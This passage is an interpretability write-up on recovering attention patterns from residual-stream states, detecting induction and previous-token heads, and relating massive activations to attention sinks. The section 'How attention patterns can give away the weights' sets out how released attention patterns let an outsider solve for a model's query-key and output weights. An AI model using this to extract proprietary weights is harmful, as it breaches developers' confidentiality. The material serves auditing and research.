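The observer can then read attention patterns from the surrogate. One layer of GPT-2 small has about 7 million parameters, and each recorded token supplies 768 equations. Roughly ten prompts of the maximum length therefore provide as many equations as unknowns. Millions of recorded tokens would provide far more equations, though many would be nearly the same.

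Recorded text also covers only part of the state space. If the recorded states never vary along some direction, an auditor can't learn from them how $M$ acts on it. This is often harmless, because patterns on similar text won't depend on that direction either. It becomes a problem when a prompt is unlike the recorded text, and those may be the prompts an auditor is worried about.

A surrogate can also match the outputs without reproducing the original's attention. By a late layer, a token's state already contains a lot of information about the surrounding text, and the surrogate's feed-forward block might use this information to produce an update that came from attention in the original. A small remaining error doesn't rule this out, and *Finite Probes Suffice* warns that its theorem gives no bound on errors outside the training data for a surrogate that fits imperfectly.

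Being allowed to overwrite states would also help. The observer could keep the state at position $i$ fixed, change the state at an earlier position $j$, and read position $i$ one layer later. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, so any change at $i$ must have come through attention. A surrogate that correctly predicts many such changes is much more credible than one that has only reproduced ordinary text. Neither *Finite Probes Suffice* nor Kim and Kim tried to recover the heads of a trained language model, so it is unknown how well any of this would work.

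### Predictors trained on known patterns

Attention patterns are much easier to predict with examples of them to train on. Some models built for long texts, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, include an indexer, a small module that scores earlier tokens with little compute so that the main attention heads can skip most of them. The indexer was trained to imitate the model's full attention, summed over heads. A predictor like this shows that the states contain enough information to estimate where attention goes, but it was trained on attention patterns, which an observer with only the states doesn't have.

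*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* trained language models to report their own attention weights. For each of 60 head-position pairs in Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to read a 32-token text and report the head's attention weight from the last token to that position. They excluded the half of each layer's heads that attended most to the first token, then chose the remaining heads whose weights varied most.

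The reports correlated strongly with the true attention weights on ordinary text. The researchers then changed the weight during the run and rescaled the rest of the row so that the row still summed to one. The reports mostly did not reflect the change, especially for heads in later layers. The models had evidently learned to predict the weight from other clues in the text. When the researchers included changed weights in the training, the reports reflected the changes much better and stayed about as accurate on ordinary text.

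This test is stricter than necessary for recovering patterns. In an unmodified model, the attention weight is a fixed function of the states that enter the layer. A predictor that learned this function perfectly would still fail the test, because it would output the weight that the head would normally have had. But a predictor that relies on loosely related clues can also score well on ordinary text, and it may fail on unusual prompts. An auditor can't distinguish the two predictors by measuring accuracy on more text of the same kind.

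Labelled examples from one head may not help with another. The same researchers trained models to report the activity of some neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward blocks) and found that the models couldn't do this for neurons or layers missing from the training data. They didn't run this test on attention weights, but each head has its own $M$, so there is little reason to expect a better result.

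### How attention patterns can give away the weights

Labelled patterns are useful for more than training a predictor. An observer with both patterns and states can often solve for the QK map directly. Dividing one weight in a row by another cancels the softmax's denominator, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = \frac{x_i^\top M (x_j - x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where the states are again normalised. Everything in this equation except $M$ is known, and the equation is linear in $M$. *Finite Probes Suffice* uses it as the last step of its procedure, after solving for the weights. An observer with pattern access can start from it, with ordinary text, without the OV maps, and regardless of what the feed-forward block does.

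Recovering $M$ takes very little data. In GPT-2 small, a row with more than 768 visible tokens generally determines $x_i^\top M$ completely, and about 768 such rows with linearly independent states determine $M$. Three prompts of 1,024 tokens contain about that many of these rows. The same prompts work for every head in every layer, because the observer has a separate attention pattern for each head.

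Rotary position encoding adds unknowns but keeps the problem linear. For a head with 64 dimensions, the score is a sum of 64 terms. Each term is an unknown matrix applied to the two states, multiplied by the sine or cosine of a known angle that depends on the distance between the tokens. The observer must therefore solve for 64 matrices instead of one, and needs correspondingly more text or a method that uses the matrices' low rank.

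A developer who treats $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as trade secrets therefore has a reason to withhold attention patterns, quite apart from the cost of supplying them. If the observer can also read the state between the attention block and the feed-forward block, the OV maps are at risk too. The attention update is

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} - x_i = \sum_h W^h \Big( \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, x_j \Big)$$

with normalised states inside the brackets, and once the patterns are known this is linear in the OV maps. In GPT-2 small, there are $12 \times 768 = 9{,}216$ unknown numbers for each coordinate of the update, and each position gives one equation, so a little over nine full-length prompts could be enough.

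Rounding offers some protection. If the developer releases patterns to two decimal places, every weight below 0.005 becomes zero, so the observer can't take its logarithm and learns only that the score was below some limit. The larger weights still give approximate equations, though, and an observer with many prompts can average out much of the rounding error. Releasing only the few largest weights in each row also protects only partly, because the ratios between those weights are still exact.

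The same equations could make brief access to attention patterns nearly as useful as permanent access for an auditor whom the developer trusts. The developer could supply patterns for a small sample of prompts, and the auditor could solve for the QK maps, check them on prompts that weren't used in the calculation, and compute all later patterns from states alone.

### What no amount of data reveals

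Even perfect data can't fully determine the weights. The best-known example is the split of $M$ into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, since changes to the two can cancel out. Morrow calculates that this makes $1/(2H)$ of a layer's query and key parameters redundant in the usual design, or about 4% with 12 heads. Rotary encoding removes most of this freedom, because the changes must then cancel out under every rotation. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the redundant parameters from 4,096 to 64.

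Some bias terms cannot be recovered either, because adding a constant vector to every key changes all the scores in a row by the same amount, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

An observer can still compute the attention pattern, because it depends only on differences between scores. The outputs can't separate two heads with the same QK map, but both have the same pattern, so the observer doesn't need to separate them to find it. Kim and Kim merge such heads into one, then remove any merged head whose contributions cancel out. They prove that two attention layers reduced this way must have the same set of heads if they agree on every input of three tokens.

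No method based on states can recover the QK map of a head that writes nothing to the residual stream. But if the developer supplied the head's attention pattern, we could learn the map from it as easily as for any other head.

The order of the heads is also arbitrary. An observer who reconstructs 12 heads from a layer's outputs gets 12 correct patterns but can't tell which one the developer calls head 5. This doesn't matter for explaining a prompt from scratch, but an auditor checking a claim in the developer's documentation about a particular head would have to identify that head by what it does.

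## Detecting previous-token and induction heads

Previous-token heads and induction heads are the heads that researchers most often identify by what they do. The standard test for both uses attention patterns and takes a few lines of code. This makes them a good case for comparing what an observer would find with and without the patterns.

### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. A model with an induction circuit predicts "B", whatever A and B are. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the A before it and writes "preceded by A" into B's residual state. In a later layer, an induction head's query at the second A encodes "the current token is A", and its keys encode the "preceded by" part of each state. The query matches the key at B, so the head attends to B. Its OV map then copies B's identity to the position of the second A, where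 the model uses it to predict the next token.

The first A is not the match, even though its state probably resembles the second A's more than B's does.

Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021 in small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues studied it in models of up to 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, at about the time the models became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Chen, Luo and Pan tested whether the heads and this improvement are causally linked in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). They trained small models while ignoring the texts that most encouraged induction heads, which made up at most a tenth of the data in the relevant period. The heads formed later or more weakly, and the models made less use of context.

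Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, took the circuit apart in a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. In two of its previous-token heads, the queries and keys were 97–98% constant across tokens. The attention score then depends almost entirely on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens:

$$s(\Delta) = \sum_p a_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the angle by which rotary encoding rotates the $p$th pair of coordinates per position, $a_p$ is the pair's strength, and $\varphi_p$ is the angle by which the key leads the query. If $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ in the fast-rotating pairs, their cosines all peak at $\Delta = 1$ and the head attends one token back. When Fittschen and colleagues removed the fast pairs, attention to the previous token fell from nearly 1 to 0.08. The induction heads relied mostly on the slow pairs, which barely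 rotate over short distances, so they can match content wherever it is.

An observer comparing the states of two neighbouring tokens would therefore find nothing in them that marks one as the other's target.

### The standard test

The test uses random tokens, so that the model can't predict them from grammar or general knowledge.

1. Draw $T$ random tokens and append a copy of them, which gives $2T$ tokens.
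2. Run the model and record every head's attention pattern.
3. For each position $i$ in the second copy, take the weight on position $i-T+1$, the token that followed the earlier occurrence. The mean of these weights is the head's induction score.
4. For each position $i$ after the first, take the weight on position $i-1$. The mean is the head's previous-token score.
5. Average over several random sequences and label the heads whose scores exceed a cutoff.

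In symbols, the two scores on one sequence are

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} A_{i,\,i-T+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{2T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2T} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

Fittschen and colleagues use 16 sequences with $T = 128$ and cutoffs of 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads. A randomly initialised model scores about 0.006. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use $T = 50$ and call the induction-head score the prefix-matching score.

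For example, the six tokens "pear drum sky pear drum sky" have $T = 3$. Suppose an idealised induction head gives a score of 3 to any token whose predecessor matches the current token, and 0 to all others.

| Position | Current token | Token after the earlier occurrence | Weight on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | pear | drum, at position 2 | $e^3/(e^3+3) = 0.87$ |
| 5 | drum | sky, at position 3 | $e^3/(e^3+4) = 0.83$ |
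| 6 | sky | pear, at position 4 | $e^3/(e^3+5) = 0.80$ |

The induction score is the mean of the last column, 0.83. In the first copy nothing matches, so the head spreads its attention evenly, with a weight of 1/2 on the previous token at position 2 and 1/3 at position 3. At positions 4 to 6 the previous token gets about 0.04. The mean of these five weights is the previous-token score, 0.19, so the head passes only the induction test.

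Induction scores fall as sequences get longer, because the softmax divides attention among more tokens. With the same scores of 3 and 0, this head's induction score would be 0.50 for $T = 14$, 0.22 for $T = 50$ and 0.10 for $T = 128$. A cutoff of 0.3 is therefore stricter for longer sequences, and papers differ widely in the lengths they use. Chen and colleagues use sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens.

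Some researchers rank heads instead of setting a score cutoff. For example, *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) selects the heads that score highest on repeated random text, then blocks their attention to speech to see whether recognition gets worse. However, some heads will rank highest even in a model with no induction heads.

### Recent results from attention patterns

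Models usually have several heads of each kind. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found eight or nine previous-token heads and three or four induction heads in each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, using a stricter measure of how selectively a head does one job.

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters that uses latent attention, a DeepSeek design in which every head in a layer computes its values and most of each key from one short shared vector. They scored all 192 heads. The five induction heads were all in layer 12, and the three strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10. S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient to have the induction heads in one layer.

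S and colleagues didn't train an ordinary model on the same data for comparison, so the clustering could have another cause. The five heads' scores of 0.19 to 0.25 can't be compared with the 0.3 cutoff, because the team measured them on short passages from children's stories instead of repeated random tokens.

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether an induction circuit survives when the model has to learn a new vocabulary. They trained a model on 100 million words of English, replaced its tokenizer, token table and output matrix, then trained it on more English in three separate runs with different random seeds. The runs' induction heads had a mean overlap of 0.83, where 1 means identical sets. Three runs that started from the same randomly initialized network, without the first stage of training, had no induction heads in common.

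One experiment tested whether the circuit mattered by copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random model. After 30 million words of further training, this model had 79% of the benefit of the full pretrained network. Copying the first layer with six random heads instead gave 37%. A hand-built circuit with no copied weights gave 102%. The attention test worked unchanged throughout because it depends on where heads attend, not on the token vectors themselves. A probe for token identity would have needed retraining after the reset, at least in the early layers.

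The standard test finds only the shape of pattern it was designed to find. Katzy and colleagues try to discover shapes automatically. They treat each attention pattern as an image, hide half of it, and train a vision model to fill in the rest. Their training set had 72 million patterns from three StarCoder2 models completing Java code. A classifier using only the patterns predicted whether a completion would be correct with 55–70% accuracy, depending on the task. Switching off heads chosen with the classifier's help improved completion accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made the model collapse. The method can direct researchers to heads worth studying, but they still have to explain the recurring shapes it finds.

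Attention patterns can also distinguish two kinds of copying that look alike in the model's output. *HeadMem* (2026) examined heads that retrieve relevant passages from a long text. In Llama and Mistral, these heads as a group attended to the token after a match, as induction heads do, while in Qwen2.5 they attended to the matching token itself.

A model's weights can narrow down the candidates for induction heads without running it on any text. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) measures how strongly a head's weights are tied to rotary position encoding. In four models, heads with weaker ties had higher induction scores, with correlations of −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were all among the 7–30% of heads with the weakest ties. Many other heads also fell in that range, so the measure gives only a shortlist.

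### Where the pattern score goes wrong

The induction score counts only exact repeats, but many induction heads in later layers match something looser. Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. In one text, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. Luger and colleagues found, using QK attribution, that the head matched a vowel sound at the end of a line. Its OV map then copied the line break, just as an ordinary induction head's would. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". A head that did only this kind of matching would score near zero on random tokens.

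A head with a single label can also have several functions. Researchers first studied one early head in the same model because it helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three functions, so the functions are probably distinct. In two of them, the head attends to the immediately preceding token, so its previous-token score would depend on how many years and long words the test text contains.

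Knowing the head's job was not enough to give an exact rule for its behavior. When tested on every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that had gone unnoticed in the patterns and the attributions.

Most heads may mix several kinds of attention. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve kinds while the model read passages from four novels. After excluding attention sinks, the median head's most common kind made up only 23% of its attention. Induction accounted for 3.4% of the total, even counting matches on a mid-layer state as well as on the token itself. A high score on repeated random tokens shows that a head can do induction, but most of its attention may be of other kinds.

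The score also doesn't measure whether the head copies anything. When Fittschen and colleagues replaced the output of their model's first feed-forward block with its average, one induction head attended to the right place more reliably, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.80. But the model became worse at copying, with its loss rising from 6.2 to 7.8.

Chen and colleagues ranked training texts by how much each one strengthened an induction head, measuring strength first by the attention pattern alone and then by how much the head's output raised the score of the correct next token. Extra copies of the texts chosen by the second measure strengthened the heads more than copies of those chosen by the first. This result is about choosing training data, and it doesn't show that the pattern score labels the wrong heads. In fact, when they removed the main induction head from their smallest model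 at various points in training, the drop in the correct token's score closely followed the head's pattern score.

### Detection without patterns

An observer who can't see attention patterns can try four substitutes. All of them can establish that the model performs induction, but only some can also identify the layer or head that performs it.

If a model predicts the second copy of a random sequence much better than the first, it must be retrieving tokens from earlier in the text. This test requires only the model's outputs. When Aoyama and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model, its performance on repeated text improved abruptly at around the same time as the best head's pattern score, although the correct token became the model's top choice slightly later. Their formula predicts when induction heads appear using only the batch size and context length, and the predicted times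 had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, also found that the previous-token and induction scores rose together to nearly 1 as the loss dropped, in small transformers trained to match and copy random vectors. They point out that several architectures without attention can solve older tests of this kind, but these architectures did much worse on the new test. Falling loss therefore shows that a model has learned to match and copy, but not which layer or head is responsible. In a network of unknown design, it wouldn't even show that attention was responsible.

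To detect previous-token heads from residual-stream states, an observer can train a classifier at each layer to identify token $i-1$ from the state at position $i$. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify tokens up to three places back. Ordinary text is poorly suited to detecting heads because a probe can predict "Star" from the state at "Wars" even if attention has moved no information between them. With random tokens, a successful probe shows that attention has moved the information by that layer.

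Probing the residual stream for the previous token usually shows the first layer where that information appears, but not which head moved it. The information may not have come from a previous-token head. A head that spreads its attention over the last few tokens also copies information from the previous one, and a probe might separate it from the mixture. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that tokens two to eight places back received more than twice as much attention as the previous token.

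Later previous-token heads are harder to detect with a probe. Fittschen and colleagues' model has strong previous-token heads in layers 1 and 4. A probe for the previous token would probably succeed from layer 1 onwards, so its results would not reveal the head in layer 4, even though that head supplied about a third of one induction head's key.

The observer can look for the induction head with a second probe that predicts B from the state at the second A. In random text, B can reach that state only by retrieval, so the first layer where this probe succeeds is probably the layer that copied B.

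Suppose the text is "pear drum sky … pear" and the model predicts "drum". The observer runs the model again with "lamp" in place of the first "pear", saves the state at "drum", and patches that state into the original run. The two states at "drum" differ only in what attention brought from the first token.

Before the previous-token head has acted, the two states are identical, so the swap does nothing. After it has acted, the swap replaces "preceded by pear" with "preceded by lamp", and the model should stop predicting "drum". Once the induction head has copied "drum" to the end of the text, the swap again has no effect. The observer can find where both steps happen by trying the swap at every layer. The experiment also shows that the information passed through the position of "drum".

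Swapping residual-stream states gives less clear results when a model has several heads of each kind. In Fittschen and colleagues' model, a swap after layer 1 would leave the first "pear" in place, so the previous-token head in layer 4 would write "preceded by pear" again. The induction heads in layers 5, 7 and 8 could still find their match, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the swapped state hardly mattered. In the latent-attention model, patching could well identify layer 12, but it couldn't show that five heads there are responsible rather than one.

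Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs can find induction features directly. In one two-layer model, researchers found a feature for "'board' comes next by induction". A single head accounted for 94% of the variation in the feature's activation, and the repeated-token test confirmed that it was an induction head. Of 586 features that came mainly from this head, 450 behaved like induction features on ordinary text, compared with 3 of 500 features from elsewhere. When the researchers switched the head off, 443 of the 450 stopped activating.

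The features also showed that the head had other functions, such as completing code. But the "board" feature had a correlation of only 0.50 with a simple rule for when "board" should come next, partly because the feature was often weakly active in unrelated text.

The autoencoder can identify which head is responsible for a behaviour because the researchers trained it on the concatenated outputs of all the heads. Those outputs aren't available to someone who has only the residual-stream states. Features found in the states could show that the behaviour occurs, but attributing it to a layer's attention would require an intervention.

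### Which claims need patterns

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model completes repeated sequences | Outputs |
| By layer 2, each state contains the previous token | States |
| Layer 12 copies from the token after a match | States, with permission to overwrite them |
| Layer 12 has five induction heads, and head 6 is the strongest | Patterns, or weights to compute them |
| Head 6 copies the token it attends to | That head's output, its OV map, or a test that switches it off |

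An observer with only the residual-stream states gets stuck at the fourth row unless they can reconstruct the individual heads from the layer's outputs. The last row is a reason not to treat access to attention patterns as the complete answer.

We could measure how well state-only detection works on Pythia-160M, an open model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Aoyama and colleagues note that only the Pythia family had checkpoints available from early enough in training to show induction heads forming. One team would receive only the states on repeated random text and could overwrite them. At each layer, the team would replace only the state at position $i-T+1$ and measure how much the state at position $i$, in the second copy, changes one layer later. They would compare this with the average change from replacing the states at other earlier positions, then repeat the test for $i-1$.

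A second team would compute the true attention patterns and score all 144 heads in the usual way. The two teams would first compare their rankings of the layers. The first team would then try to reconstruct individual heads with a surrogate layer and match them to the real ones, ignoring their order. Testing the state-only method on checkpoints from before the induction heads form would show how often it detects induction heads that aren't there.

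The random sequences would leave out fuzzy induction, so the teams would also need texts with rhymes, translations and paired lists. The standard score does not reliably identify induction heads on these texts, so the second team would have to examine the attention patterns and switch heads off. Luger and colleagues have published views of every head in another open model, Gemma 3 1B, where the teams could look for suitable examples.

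## Attention sinks and whether large residual values reveal them

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average in a model with 15 billion parameters. Sinks are probably the easiest kind of attention to infer from residual states, because in many models a few coordinates of a sink's state are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These values, called massive activations, are visible to anyone with access to only the states.

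Inferring attention sinks from massive activations in the residual stream works well in some models and badly in others. Some models have sinks without massive activations, and others have massive activations but few sinks.

### Measuring a sink

The simplest measure for a head is the mean attention weight that later tokens give the first token:

$$\sigma_h = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A^h_{i1}$$

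Here $T$ is the number of tokens. The sum skips the first row of the pattern because the first token can attend only to itself. If the other tokens in a four-token text give the first token weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the head scores 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.36, the mean of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, average this score over heads and layers and call it sink mass. In their small softmax model, sink mass was 31.6% for texts of 96 tokens and 12.6% for texts of 768. Even attention would give 4.4% and 0.8%, which is higher than the paper's baseline of $1/T$ because early tokens have few others to attend to. The sink's share of attention therefore fell in the longer texts, but it rose from about 7 times an even share to about 16 times.

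Other researchers locate the sink by counting heads. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, leave out the first 16 query positions and call a head a sink head if its mean weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. They define the sink as forming at the first layer where at least half the heads are sink heads. Across 24 combinations of cutoffs, the median layer was always 4 in Qwen2.5 and 7 in Qwen3, but it ranged from 6 to 11 in GLM-Z1. Claims about when a sink appears can therefore depend on the definition.

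All these measures use only the first column of each attention pattern, so they are trivial to compute with pattern access.

### Why models have sinks

Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023, while trying to run language models on endless text by caching only the keys and values of recent tokens. As Rizwan and colleagues recount, the models' predictions became far worse once the first few tokens dropped out of the cache. Permanently keeping four of those tokens in the cache solved the problem, although they carried almost no meaning.

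The most common explanation for attention sinks is that they absorb a head's attention when no earlier token is relevant. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing, but attending to a token with a small value vector has nearly the same effect.

Rizwan and colleagues found some support for this by changing only what their model was trained to predict. Sink mass was 31.6% when the model had to predict every token, but 4.9% when it had to predict only the answer to a question at the end, barely above what uniform attention would give. The models were tiny, though, and the three runs behind the 31.6% figure ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%.

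A second explanation is that sinks limit how much information mixes across tokens. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, so after many layers the tokens' states could become too similar. A third explanation is that some computations require a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves this for tasks in which the model must respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing.

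The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats the main explanations of sinks as complementary. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes some sinks that broadcast content to other tokens and whose positions depend on the text.

None of these explanations requires massive activations. They give reasons for a model to learn a sink, but a model could build one in several ways.

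### How a massive activation becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the usual route in the Llama and Qwen families.

Attention sinks start with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. An attention block therefore applies the same linear map to that token in every prompt. In the early layers, this map turns the first token's state towards a particular direction, $s$.

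An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. In these models the block multiplies two functions of the state together, and for a few output coordinates $k$ the result is approximately

$$F_k(n) \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top n)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

where $n$ is the normalised state, $\theta$ is its angle to $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is unusually large. Llama 2 7B has $d = 4096$. A random state would typically have a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$, which makes $d\cos^2\theta$ about 1. A state with a cosine of 0.5 makes it 1,024. Since the affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, they all become large together, in nearly fixed proportions.

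These values stay in the residual stream until a later layer cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 layers adds them and the 31st subtracts them. In Qwen3 8B, the seventh of 36 layers adds them and the last two subtract them. An observer who sees only the final states would therefore miss them.

Normalisation comes next. Suppose two different first tokens have the states $(1000, 500, 2, -1)$ and $(1100, 550, -1, 3)$. Dividing each by its root-mean-square size gives

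$$(1.789,\ 0.894,\ 0.004,\ -0.002) \quad\text{and}\quad (1.789,\ 0.894,\ -0.002,\ 0.005)$$

The huge coordinates have shrunk to a moderate size, and the differences between the two tokens have almost disappeared. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between such states in Llama 2 7B.

Each head multiplies this nearly constant vector by $W_K$, so the first token's key is also nearly constant. If a head's queries usually align with that key, the first token gets a high score in almost any text. If it scores 6 and each of 100 other tokens scores 0, it receives 80% of the attention. In a head whose queries align better with ordinary keys, the first token gets no extra attention.

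In the seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations at the first position, but they rarely did so later in a text. The main exceptions are full stops and line breaks. At these tokens, heads in early layers attend mostly to the token itself, much like at the first token, which can attend only to itself.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, showed that the first position isn't special in itself. When they stopped the token at position 10 in Llama-2-7B from attending to anything before it, it became a sink. Amplifying the difference between the token's attention output and the average output also created a sink there. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor didn't, so making a vector longer isn't enough.

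### The norm proxy

These results suggest a simple test for someone who has only the states. At each layer boundary, compare the length of the first state with the typical length of the others:

$$r = \frac{\|x_1\|}{\operatorname{median}_{j>1}\|x_j\|}$$

If $r$ jumps from about 1 to 50 between two layers, the observer predicts that the first token will be a sink from the next layer onwards. The delay arises because attention comes before the feed-forward block within a layer. The observer can also compute $r$ for every position, to catch sinks at full stops and line breaks, and check that a few coordinates account for most of a state's length. Checking the coordinates is useful because normalisation removes overall length, so a long state with ordinary proportions shouldn't produce a sink this way.

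Large residual values predict which token will be a sink and roughly where in the network it will become one, but not which heads will attend to it, because that depends on each head's query and key weights.

The first token's residual state also can't predict how a head's attention to the sink varies between prompts. In a language model, that state can't depend on any later token, so two prompts with the same first token have the same first state at every layer, apart from rounding. Many models begin every prompt with the same special token. When prompts share a first token, any difference in how much attention it receives must come from the other tokens.

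In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) found that three of GPT-2's induction heads gave the first token 79–97% of their attention on ordinary text. On repeated random tokens, induction heads gave most of their attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. The first token's state would have been the same in both cases, even though the attention it received differed greatly.

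### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Sun and colleagues tested the link by training a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one thing at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads whose mean attention to the first token exceeds a cutoff.

| Change to the model or its training | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% |
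| Also normalise each block's output | 520 | 44.7% |
| The same, but normalise only queries and keys on the way into attention | 92 | 42.0% |
| Replace normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% |
| Add a gate to each channel of the attention output, controlled by the current state | 202 | 4.5% |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

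All six models predicted text about equally well. The proxy gives false negatives in the second, third and fourth rows, where the large values mostly disappear but the sinks remain. Sun and colleagues found that the model with the squashing function still used its first token as a stable reference point.

The last row is closer to a false positive. The activation is ten times larger than in the original model, but the sink ratio is less than a third as high. Sun and colleagues conclude that models learn sinks mainly to help predict from nearby text, by letting heads ignore distant tokens. Judging sink strength by activation size would rank these two models in the wrong order. The two measures also moved in opposite directions when Sun and colleagues doubled the original model's training data. The largest activation fell to 1,848 and the sink ratio rose to 63.3%.

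The gating experiments in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* also separate attention sinks from large residual values. The gates multiply part of the attention calculation by learned numbers between 0 and 1. Each activation figure below is the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 0.467 |
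| On the value vectors | 125 | 0.297 |
| On each head's output, shared between heads | 286 | 0.301 |
| On each head's output, separate for each head | 94 | 0.048 |

The gate on the value vectors reduced the largest activation by 88% but attention to the first token by only about a third. With separate gates on the heads' outputs, both nearly disappeared. This fits the idea that sinks hold unused attention, since a head that can close its own gate doesn't need a sink. Someone looking only at activations would see almost no sign of sinks in the two middle models, even though their first token still received about 30% of all attention.

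Rizwan and colleagues report another separation between sinks and large activations, but it is much less convincing. They replaced the ordinary residual sum with block attention residuals, which let a layer vary how it combines the outputs of earlier blocks. The largest activation fell by 60%, from 97.9 to 38.9, while sink mass rose from 0.183 to 0.202. These models had only about a million parameters, and the rise in sink mass was much smaller than the spread between runs, which was 0.10 with the ordinary sum and 0.18 with the new residuals. At 768 tokens, the model with the new residuals had the lower sink mass, and neither model had learned its task.

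One variant of softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, notes that this change removes the attention sink but leaves the massive activations in place.

### Timing and clamping in trained models

Auditors usually have to work with existing models, and in these the evidence on timing mostly supports using large residual values as a proxy for attention sinks. Li compared the layer where the first token's largest value jumps with the layer where attention to that token jumps. The value jumped two layers before attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia-410m, and at the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

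Yang and Song found exceptions in Qwen3. Under their definition, a sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. The extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in every case, so the proxy would have placed the sink three layers too late for the 10 prompts with early sinks. But early sinks seem to be rare in longer texts. In 499 of 500 texts of 256 tokens, the sink formed at layer 7.

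Where the timing of the sink varied between prompts, statistics on how the states of all the tokens spread out across different directions also improved predictions of whether a sink would form at the next layer. Average precision rose from 0.857 to 0.913. The baseline already used attention patterns from the current layer, so this doesn't show how well states would predict sinks on their own. The improvement also varied between sets of prompts.

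Removing the massive activations is a stronger test than comparing their timing. Li set the three largest coordinates to zero or to a typical value at every layer boundary and measured attention to the first token.

| Model | Attention before clamping | Attention after clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 |

Clamping almost eliminated Llama's sink, but the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia survived. Llama uses RMSNorm and full rotary encoding. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, and Li suggests that they create their sinks in another way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying models with learned query biases and position vectors. Other models have sinks despite lacking at least one of the components that matter in GPT-2, so no single mechanism can explain all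 sinks. However, the clamping experiment used only eight texts, and other large coordinates may have helped preserve the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Clamping the massive activations made all three models far worse at predicting text. Their losses rose from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, whereas clamping random coordinates raised them by at most 0.18. Someone who could overwrite states but not see attention patterns would have found that all three models depend on their massive activations. The attention patterns show that in GPT-2 and Pythia the damage did not come from destroying the sinks, which would have been a natural conclusion without them.

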